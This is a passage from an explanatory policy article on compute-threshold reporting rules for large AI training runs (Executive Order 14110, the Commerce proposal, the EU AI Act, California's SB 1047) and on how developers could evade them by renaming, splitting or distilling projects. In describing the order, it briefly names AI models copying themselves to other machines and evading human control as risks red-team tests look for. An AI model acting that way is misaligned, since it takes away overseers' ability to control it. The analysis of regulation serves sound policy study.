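# Reporting rules for large AI training runs, and clauses against evasion by renaming or restructuring

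## What a reporting rule must define, and how a project can fall outside it

A reporting rule for AI training requires developers to tell a government about their largest projects. They may have to report that they are training a very large model, describe how they protect it from theft, or share safety test results. The United States introduced such a rule by executive order in October 2023, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25, and several American states have since passed their own laws.

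Developers run computations constantly, and most are too small to interest a government, so a reporting law must define the few that matter. A precise definition is easy to apply, but developers can design projects to fall outside it. Loosening the definition makes it harder to evade but leaves some doubt about who has to report. Tax authorities, banking supervisors and drug regulators faced the same problem decades before anyone trained a large AI model.

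### Training a model, and counting the work

A large AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model goes through a vast body of text and predicts each small fragment (token) from the ones before it. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions.

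Other stages then adapt the result. Fine-tuning continues training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are scored, for example by human raters, a second model or a program that checks arithmetic, and training adjusts the parameters to favour answers like those that scored well. In distillation, the developer trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one.

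Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each start from the parameters the previous stage produced, and nothing in the mathematics marks the end of a project. Legislators therefore have to decide whether these stages count as one training run or several.

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which a duty applies. For pre-training, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

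C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer knows both inputs before training starts, so it also knows that this model will be above the European limit and below the American one of 2023.

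Operations can also be counted from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The model above would need about 190,000 such chip-weeks, and more in practice, since chips never run at full speed for long. The EU's guidelines correct for this with the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is now the number of chips, L the time they run, H their top speed and U the share of that speed they actually reach. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical account of its own models, applies this formula.

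Deciding which chips belong in N is harder than the arithmetic. The developer of *Thomson* kept 32 extra chips running through every reinforcement-learning stage solely so that another model could score the answers, and it counted them as a separate block. A less scrupulous firm might well have classed those chips as quality control and left them out.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to forecast, because the model has to generate its answers before anyone can score them, and long answers take more compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes training a small model with a larger "teacher" model running alongside, which in theory should have taken slightly more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. After the initial phase, each step took less time because the small model had learned the teacher's more concise way of reasoning. So a developer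 can calculate its pre-training total in advance, but its reinforcement-learning total depends partly on how long the answers turn out to be.

There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later enhancements. Heim and Koessler (2024) thought regulators should count the same way. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the pre-training total, and the largest addition they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They thought measuring it again for every modified copy would take a lot of work for very little benefit.

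That advice is now dated. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) treats large-scale reinforcement learning as the normal source of reasoning ability in leading models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which has a separate limit for computation after pre-training. A regulator can safely ignore a stage that adds 1 percent to a run's computation, but ignoring a stage that adds a third would leave a large share of the computation uncounted.

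### Why governments count computation

Governments want to know how dangerous a model will be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. The developer can estimate the training computation in advance and measure it afterwards. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, because a data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the model. Runs that use more computation also cost more. At an optimistic 2024 rental price, they put a run of 10^26 operations at about 70 million dollars and one of 10^25 at about 7 million, so a high reporting threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

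Computation is only indirectly linked to danger. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with more capability, and more capability tends to go with more risk. These correlations are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call computation a very crude proxy for risk. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples of how it fails. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, was far smaller than a leading language model, but when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

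Capability can also grow without much counted computation. Pistillo and colleagues report that some techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and a few as much as an increase of more than twentyfold. A model can also give better answers if it uses more computation each time it answers, which is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it surveyed attaches duties to training and none to inference.

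Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 policy primer, warns that developers may game the threshold and that scrutiny may fall on models no riskier than those below it. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest here, but both points are fair. How much they matter depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. A proxy this crude would be hard to defend if it triggered a ban, but if it triggers only a reporting duty, the developer of a harmless model just has some extra paperwork. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on this basis, as a first filter before closer tests. Their argument is weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because its developer files no report and the model is never tested more closely.

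The proxy also doesn't determine where the limit should be. Four of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above a set level, and those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

### What the drafters have to decide

A reporting rule must define who reports. This is obvious when a single company owns the chips, trains the model and sells it, but not when a developer rents its chips, hires a contractor for the last stage of training and places the finished model in a subsidiary. The law can put the duty on whoever runs the computation, whoever controls the model or whoever sells it. It can also treat affiliates, meaning companies under common control, as one company.

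The more a required report costs to prepare or reveals, the more a developer will spend to stay outside the rule. A developer has little reason to avoid filing a one-page notice that a run exists, but more reason to avoid disclosing test results and security arrangements or taking on a continuing duty to report accidents.

The timing of a reporting duty limits which tests the law can use. A duty that applies at the planning stage can use an estimate of computation, which the developer can make by then, but not a test of capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it. A duty that starts at release can rely on capability tests, but it comes too late to protect a half-finished model from theft and never applies to a model that the developer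 only uses internally. A duty to report during training suits a running total of computation, and it arises on the day the total passes the limit.

The hardest choice is what counts as one project. Lawmakers must decide whether a developer who saves a model's parameters and resumes training eight months later has started a new run, whether a model and its ten fine-tuned copies are one model or eleven, and whether to count the compute an older model used to generate training data. These decisions determine a model's cumulative compute, which is the sum over every stage that a law attributes to that model.

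Someone also has to keep the definition current. *Legal Considerations* describes the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many million operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial machines reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became outdated, and the controls then did little for several years.

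An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but public consultation on an American regulation still takes from several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, courts no longer defer to an American agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a legislature that wants an agency to be able to redefine the covered models should say so explicitly. It should also word that power carefully, because a power to change the number in a threshold might not include a power to change what is counted.

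### Rules and standards

Lawyers treat the general version of this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, for the case in front of it. Rules typically take more work to write. Standards tend to take more work to follow and apply, because each person has to predict what the law will require, and each adjudicator has to work it out again. People also follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

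Drafting a precise rule takes work once, whereas a standard takes work to interpret every time it is applied. The drafting is therefore worthwhile for common situations, but a standard may be better for rare and varied ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out training runs at the leading edge, and only once or twice a year each. With perhaps a dozen such runs a year, frequency alone favours a standard.

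Each of those dozen events costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and the developer wants an answer before it spends the money, so predictability matters more than one would expect from so few events. The number also depends on the definition, and would rise from a dozen to thousands if the limit were lower or every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model.

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), a later encyclopedia entry, Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A law settled in advance can be a single number or forty pages of distinctions. Critics often call compute thresholds rigid when they are really objecting that the thresholds are too simple, since a single number will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Drafters can reduce both errors by adding detail, such as a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological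 data, and developers can still look up whether a model is covered.

In reporting law, the rule is a closed definition, meaning a list, a number or a fixed set of features that determines whether a project is reportable. A catch-all clause covers cases outside that definition. Some catch-alls are similarity tests, which cover anything "substantially similar" to a listed item or with similar performance. Others depend on the purpose of an arrangement. A law can have both a closed definition and a catch-all, and it can also let a regulator designate a specific model or developer regardless of any numerical threshold.

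When a law's scope is uncertain, *Legal Considerations* notes, some companies comply too much out of caution, others comply too little by accident and suffer for it, and the public pays for the litigation. Under a reporting duty, too much compliance produces many reports with nothing important in them. A closed definition, by contrast, becomes less effective over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) describes legal rules whose proxy stops working because of careless drafting or new technology, until the rule is useless or worse, and examines compute thresholds with this problem in mind.

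Regulators may notice the problems with a catch-all clause more easily than those with a numerical threshold. An overbroad clause brings them needless filings and angry letters from lawyers, while a project that avoids reporting by staying below the threshold leaves no paperwork.

### Relabelling, splitting and substitution

Relabelling means giving a project a name or status that the rule does not cover, without changing the planned computation. For example, a developer might call its model a research prototype or file the next stage under a new code name.

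Splitting means dividing one project among stages, dates or companies so that no part is reportable. Pistillo and colleagues collect warnings about "creative ways" of accounting for computation, about outsourcing, and about developers who might train several models below the limit and combine their outputs. These warnings are plausible predictions based on incentives, but they do not document what AI companies have done.

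Substitution means reaching much the same result by a method that the rule does not count. A developer can use more compute for inference, or distil a stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to get comparable capability with substantially less computation, possibly below the regulatory limit. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* suggests why developers might prefer distillation. It reads recent research as showing that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a pre-trained model could already do, since the original model matches or beats the trained one when given enough attempts. Distillation can carry new reasoning into the smaller model. If that is right, the same amount of computation may add more capability when used to copy a strong model than to improve a weak one.

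Heim and Koessler consider computation hard to circumvent because a developer that trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. That loss of capability can deter a developer from shrinking its project, but not from relabeling or splitting it, since the developer still performs all the planned computation and changes only how it is recorded. The argument also has little force against substitution, where the developer changes its methods.

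Many projects fall below a reporting threshold without any attempt at evasion, because algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, as opposed to active circumvention. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods for language models have the same effect as doubling computation every 8.4 months. At that pace, a project that needed exactly the threshold amount last year needs about 37 percent of it now, so its developer doesn't have to report it even though the model is just as capable. The estimate is loose (the 95 percent range runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the one-year figure between 16 and 56 percent), but the amount of computation needed is clearly falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) says any training threshold depends on models trainable below it staying harmless, and steady algorithmic progress undermines that condition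 even when nobody evades the rule.

Splitting and substitution also have legitimate uses, so an evasive project can look identical to an honest one from the outside. Developers routinely follow pre-training with reinforcement learning. Firms hire contractors because they are good at the job, and distil models because small ones are cheap to run.

A law can respond by having investigators judge whether the developer would have arranged the project the same way if the reporting threshold had been different. They then need emails, dates and some idea of normal practice, which changes every year in this field. Alternatively, the law can require all linked stages to be added together, regardless of motive, who performs them or what they are called. This removes the need to investigate intent, but it also covers developers who weren't trying to evade the rule. That seems acceptable when the duty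 is only to file a report, provided that the law clearly defines "linked".

### A worked example

Suppose a reporting law sets a compute threshold T. A developer pre-trains a model with 0.8T and later uses 0.3T for reinforcement learning on the same model. Neither stage reaches T, but together they use 1.1T. The reinforcement learning uses 37.5 percent as much compute as the pre-training, far more than the 1 percent that once made such stages seem negligible.

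In Version A the developer gives the reinforcement learning a new project name. In Version B another company does the reinforcement learning. In Version C the developer instead uses 0.2T to distil an older model, which it trained with 2T, into a new one.

| Version | What the developer does | Each stage alone | All linked stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renames the reinforcement-learning stage | 0.8T and 0.3T | 1.1T |
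| B | Has another company carry out that stage | 0.8T and 0.3T | 1.1T |
| C | Distils a new model from an older one | 0.2T | 2.2T, if the older model counts |

Version A splits the run by renaming part of it, which works only under a law that counts each named project separately. If the law tracks the parameters from stage to stage, the new name makes no difference. Version B splits the run between companies. A provision on affiliates covers this when both companies have the same owner, but not when one is an independent contractor. In that case the law has to attach the count to the model itself or to the customer who ordered the work. Even then, each company may have only its own figures. The contractor knows about its 0.3T but may not know how much went into the model it received.

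Version C, the substitution, is the hardest to cover. The new model's parameters were not trained in the 2T run, so a count that follows parameters reaches only 0.2T. The older model may have been reported when it was trained, or it may predate the law. Counting its full 2T towards the new model would close the gap, but the same rule would add a large model's training to the count for every small model distilled from it, including many that don't interest the regulator.

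## The first American rule: Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's proposal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but section 4.2 affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model" (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023).

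The company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it guarded them. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help with biological weapons or copy itself to other machines. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models.

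An executive order cannot impose duties like these on companies unless a statute allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president may require reports, inspect books and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence. On that basis, Commerce argued that makers of military equipment and security software would want to put these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was building the models and whether they were reliable and hard to steal. The act also forbids publishing what companies submit, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

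### The survey, the proposal and the revocation

Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note, summarises a speech in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government would use the act to make companies disclose their largest models. Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A survey sent to known companies hardly needs a precise definition, but it misses any developer the agency does not know about.

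*Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that Commerce collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers. Commerce did not disclose in its later proposal how many replied or whether any of them planned a run above the limit. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the limit for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The replies therefore probably dealt mostly with plans, security and data centres.

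In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed the quarterly reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months, and would do the same for large clusters. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to reply. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 330 hours per company if 15 companies reported.

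After its first notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The requirement makes evasion riskier, because a developer that had reported one run and then split the next in two to avoid reporting it would have to tell the government that it had no reportable activity, and defend that statement if asked.

The bureau also settled some details that a developer might otherwise exploit. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the proposal counts that step as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting it as one. The order had defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second and able to perform 10^20 operations a second. The bureau dropped the single-data-centre condition so that an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading connected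 machines over two sites. But it also raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, which exempted clusters with slower links.

The drafters were not as careful about training runs. Their proposal has no clause that adds several runs together, treats affiliates as one company, or addresses arrangements made to avoid reporting. It covers American companies and their foreign branches, but its definition does not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

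Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for fuller quarterly reports and for notice within a week when a model behaved unexpectedly. Commerce had not finalised the rule as of November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and with it the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and some states later passed their own reporting laws.

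### A description of danger and a pair of numbers

The order gave two definitions of the models it covered. Under the broader one, a dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, generally learns without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

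The other definition was meant to apply only until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences.

A developer can check the 10^26 limit with a multiplication, but to apply the broad definition it has to decide what counts as broad data, high performance, a serious risk and an easy modification, and then test a finished model. *Legal Considerations* draws the same contrast between subjective evaluation and objective criteria. It also points out that under the interim definition, crossing the limit was necessary and sufficient for a general model to be reportable, so no general model below it had to be reported, however dangerous.

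The order's broad definition came closest to a catch-all clause. It would have covered many renamed or rebuilt models, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how the developer trained it. But it could not trigger a report by itself while the interim limits applied. Commerce had wide discretion to write conditions that drew on the definition, but in 2024 it again proposed a compute threshold, covering "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, with no test of capability.

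The proposal might still have required some reporting based on a model's capability. A company that gave notice of a large cluster would also have received questions about its dual-use foundation models, which the proposal defined in the order's broad words, without a compute threshold. So a developer with a big data centre might have had to answer questions about a model at half the compute limit. The text is unclear on this, because elsewhere in it the bureau wrote that it meant the requirements only for models that meet its technical conditions, which suggests that such a model would be exempt.

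Applying the lower biological limit also took some judgement, because the order did not define "primarily" in the phrase "using primarily" or specify how to measure the biological share of the training data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model, trained by a Chinese team, at six times the limit, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. It also found Galactica, a language model trained with over 10^23 operations on text and some biological data. Galactica probably fell outside the rule because biological data made up a minority of its training data. Epoch AI calls this a potential regulatory gap, since a general model could train on every known protein sequence and still be trained mostly on text.

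So the biological limit, unlike the general one, covered models that already existed. They included ESM3, a protein model trained with over 10^24 operations, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. But Commerce left biological models out of the quarterly rule and promised a separate survey.

### Four ways under the limit

The fullest analysis of the gaps in the order's compute threshold came out shortly before the order was revoked. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques that reduce training computation and proposed a fix for each. They analysed the order but did not discuss Commerce's proposed definition of training. They also warned that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

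The order did not specify whether computation spent on fine-tuning counts. A developer could therefore train a model to just below 10^26 operations, continue training it on general data, call that fine-tuning, and argue that the model had never crossed the limit. Commerce's proposal would have counted fine-tuning, because it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it applied the limit to a training run, whereas the order had applied it to a model, which has a single total across all stages. If each stage counted as a separate run, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations in total without any one run reaching the limit, and the proposal did not specify where one run ends and the next begins.

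Pistillo and Villalobos decided against copying the word "cumulative" from the EU's AI Act, which counts fine-tuning toward a model's total computation. Most fine-tuning adds little computation, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Under a cumulative count, every modified version of a model above the reporting limit would also be above it. They instead proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original computation, whether in one stage or several.

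The 15 percent comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates computation to prediction error. In the law they used, error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. Error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2 percent, which is large enough to be statistically detectable. The increase in computation that produces it is

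0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

This is weak support for a legal limit. The scaling law describes pre-training, where more computation means more of the same kind of text, and fine-tuning on chosen examples may work quite differently. A footnote in the same paper quotes researchers who describe drastic gains on some tasks from additional training amounting to 0.1 to 1 percent of the original. A detectable fall in error also does not necessarily mean that a model has gained a dangerous ability.

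The rule would leave a small gap of its own. A developer could pre-train with 99 percent of the permitted computation, add 14 percent more in fine-tuning, and finish about 13 percent over the limit without having to report it. One of their illustrations doesn't follow from the rule. They write that a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would come within the American threshold, but 15 percent more brings it only to about 1.7 × 10^25. They seem to have taken 15 percent of the limit instead of 15 percent of the model's own computation.

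**Reusing a model.** Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with kickstarting and reincarnation, two related reinforcement learning methods in which a new system learns faster with help from one already trained. Neither the order nor the EU's AI Act mentions any of the three. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the computation needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten. They suggest either making the new model reportable whenever the model it learned from was above the limit, or lowering the limit tenfold, to 10^25 operations, for any model built this way.

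A tenfold reduction is near the top of a mixed set of results. Kickstarted systems matched ordinary ones in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut the computation needed to match an earlier system by a factor of 10 to 15, but the computation needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. Several of the distillation examples compare the sizes of teacher and student, but a model a tenth as large is not necessarily as good. In plots of performance against computation, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less of it than ordinary ones, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

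The fix based on the teacher model does not depend on any of these numbers, but it does require regulators to know about the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells only a small copy. Under the order, the developer would still have had to report the large model, because the duty applied to training rather than release. Concealing the model would have violated the order rather than exploited a gap in it.

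**Expanding a model.** A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. Published savings in computation range from about 20 to 76 percent, mostly for models that were very small by 2024 standards. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the limit for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The higher limit would let a developer use 2.5 times as much computation without reporting, and the evidence does not show which limit is better.

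Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can reduce training computation about a hundredfold, with even larger trade-offs possible in mathematics and coding. They would convert the extra computation into its training equivalent and add it to the total. Their example raises the computation per request from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, which they describe as three orders of magnitude, though it is four.

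A larger difficulty is that this quantity can change after training. Customers could later use more compute to run a finished model, which might then become reportable even though its developer had done nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves expect that regulators would struggle to monitor hundreds of smaller models, and that the running costs might deter developers.

All of these repairs except the one for fine-tuning share another drawback. Under a single limit the developer only has to count operations, but different limits for reused and expanded models would also require it to classify its method, and the boundaries between methods are unclear. If an older model wrote a tenth of the training examples, somebody must decide whether that is distillation and whether the limit drops tenfold. The number of extra reports would have been modest at first. At the end of 2024 fewer than 20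 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations, by the count that Pistillo and Villalobos used, and none was known to have passed 10^26.

### The worked example under the American texts

If the threshold T is 10^26 operations, the developer in the earlier example uses 8 × 10^25 for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

| Version | Executive Order 14110, interim limit | Commerce's proposal | With the repairs of Pistillo and Villalobos |
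|---|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | No clear answer: 1.1T if the later stage counts | No clear answer: the later stage is training, but perhaps a separate run | Reportable: the stage is 37.5 percent of the original |
| B: another company does the stage | No clear answer on the total, or on who reports it | Probably not reportable: each company conducts a run below T | The total counts, but neither company clearly has the duty |
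| C: distilled from an older model | No provision for reuse: 0.2T is below the limit | Not reportable: the new run uses 0.2T | Reportable, through the teacher's 2T or a limit of 0.1T |

A new name has no legal effect in Version A under any of these texts. The developer might still avoid reporting by claiming that reinforcement learning is a separate run, which it could do without renaming anything. One sentence defining a run as all the training that goes into one model would have ruled out that claim.

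That sentence would not be enough for Version B. Commerce's proposal puts the duty on the person "conducting" the run, and each company conducts only its own part, even if the same parent owns both.

In Version C, the proposal would have covered the older model's 2T run only if the run took place while the rule was in force, because the quarterly notice covers only the current quarter and the next six months.

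The duty to report clusters might have caught some training runs that the limit on runs missed. A cluster at the reporting threshold needs about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or a month at a more realistic 40 percent. Developers working near the limit would therefore often own a reportable cluster, and they would have to report it even if they renamed or split the run. Once they had, the bureau could ask what they were training. A developer that rented its chips might avoid this duty too, because the cloud company owned the cluster. The order planned for cloud companies to report customers who trained very large models, but only if those customers were foreign.

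## Two general tests proposed for AI: California's SB 1047 and a draft treaty

In 2024, while the Commerce Department was preparing its rule, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February. It used a performance test alongside the same limit of 10^26 operations. The bill would have required the developer of a "covered model" to secure the model, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol for it. The developer would also have had to certify its compliance to the state every year and report safety incidents, so the definition of a covered model also determined who had to report.

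### The performance clause

The version the Senate passed in May covered two groups of models. The first was any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second was any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that developers commonly use to compare leading models. The April print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) already contained this wording for the second group.

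The first draft was looser still. As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability", so a developer could not have escaped by doing badly on a single test. The words "in 2024" originally appeared beside the 10^26 limit, which could have confined it to models trained that year. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee called this a drafting leftover. In the April print, the year describes the comparison model instead, which permanently fixes the standard of performance at the 2024 level.

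According to *Legal Considerations*, the clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against better algorithms. In effect, it set a second compute threshold, which each developer had to determine for itself and which fell every year.

### What the clause would cover in 2026

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given level of performance by g every year. In 2026, two years after the reference date, a developer could match a 10^26 model of 2024 with

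C = 10^26 / g^2

operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put g at 3. They rely on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which is closer to 2.7-fold a year and has a 95 percent range of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, so a 6-fold rate is near the fast end. A 60-fold rate is far outside the range and serves only as a stress test. The costs below use Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations.

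| Yearly improvement | Basis | Computation that matches a 10^26 model of 2024 | Cost at the 2024 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of Ho's range | 3.1 × 10^25 | $22 million |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, from Ho's central estimate | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million |
| 6-fold | Near the fast end of Ho's range | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 60-fold | Stress test | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

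At a rate of 3-fold a year, the clause would now have a limit close to the European Union's 10^25. At 60-fold, it would cover work that a university department could easily afford. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations is outside the clause at 3-fold and inside it at 6-fold, and Ho's range includes both rates. The limits implied by these two rates differ by a factor of four in 2026 and would differ by a factor of 32 in 2029.

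There is some reason to take faster rates seriously. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while the bill asked about benchmark scores, which distillation and reinforcement learning can raise independently of text prediction. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold.

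The developer would also have had to compare its own model with one that nobody could test, because no model trained with 10^26 operations was known in 2024. It would have had to use a scaling law to estimate the other model's scores, and the word "similar" would have left some more room for argument.

The bill's main duties also began before training, when the developer had only a forecast. Cloud companies would also have had to make a forecast, because the bill required them to vet any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. At the 60-fold rate, about 150 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a week would have been enough.

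Under SB 1047, a developer unsure whether its model was covered would have had to meet all of the bill's safety requirements to be sure of complying, rather than just file a notice.

### From a wider limit to a narrower one

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics said the clause would over time cover smaller models with similar general capability. The clause was meant to do this. A better objection is that the performance standard was fixed. Performance that seemed alarming in 2024 might be ordinary by 2030, but every model that reached it would still be covered.

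The April text let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22, because a developer that wanted the exemption before training had to certify a model it could not yet test.

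The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that this was confusing, and removed the exemption in June. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the change for making the bill more costly without making anyone safer. That seems right for models well behind the leading ones, because their developers could have made the comparison fairly easily.

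By then Wiener had replaced the performance clause with a minimum training cost. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than 100 million dollars. The developer was to reasonably assess the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

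The important change is from "or" to "and". Under the May text a model was covered if it passed either test, so the performance clause could only add models. Under the final text it had to pass both, so the cost floor could only remove them. If p is the price of one operation in dollars, the final text's limit was effectively the larger of

10^26 and 10^8 / p.

Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about 100 million dollars. At that price, the two limits would have been equal at the start. If the price of computing then halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. At Heim and Koessler's lower price, the limit would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the first day. Cheaper computing would therefore have narrowed the final text's coverage, whereas better algorithms widened the May text's coverage every year.

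The final text required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but gave it no power over the cost floor, which rose only with inflation. The Assembly committee justified the updates partly by saying that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. But such a model cost roughly $10 million, so the agency could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models, as long as the floor stayed at $100 million. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* makes the general point that the compute threshold could only exclude models from coverage, not add them.

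The floor did make the test clear for small companies. A start-up with 20 million dollars to spend on training knew, without studying algorithmic progress, that it was not training a covered model from scratch. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Copies and fine-tuned models

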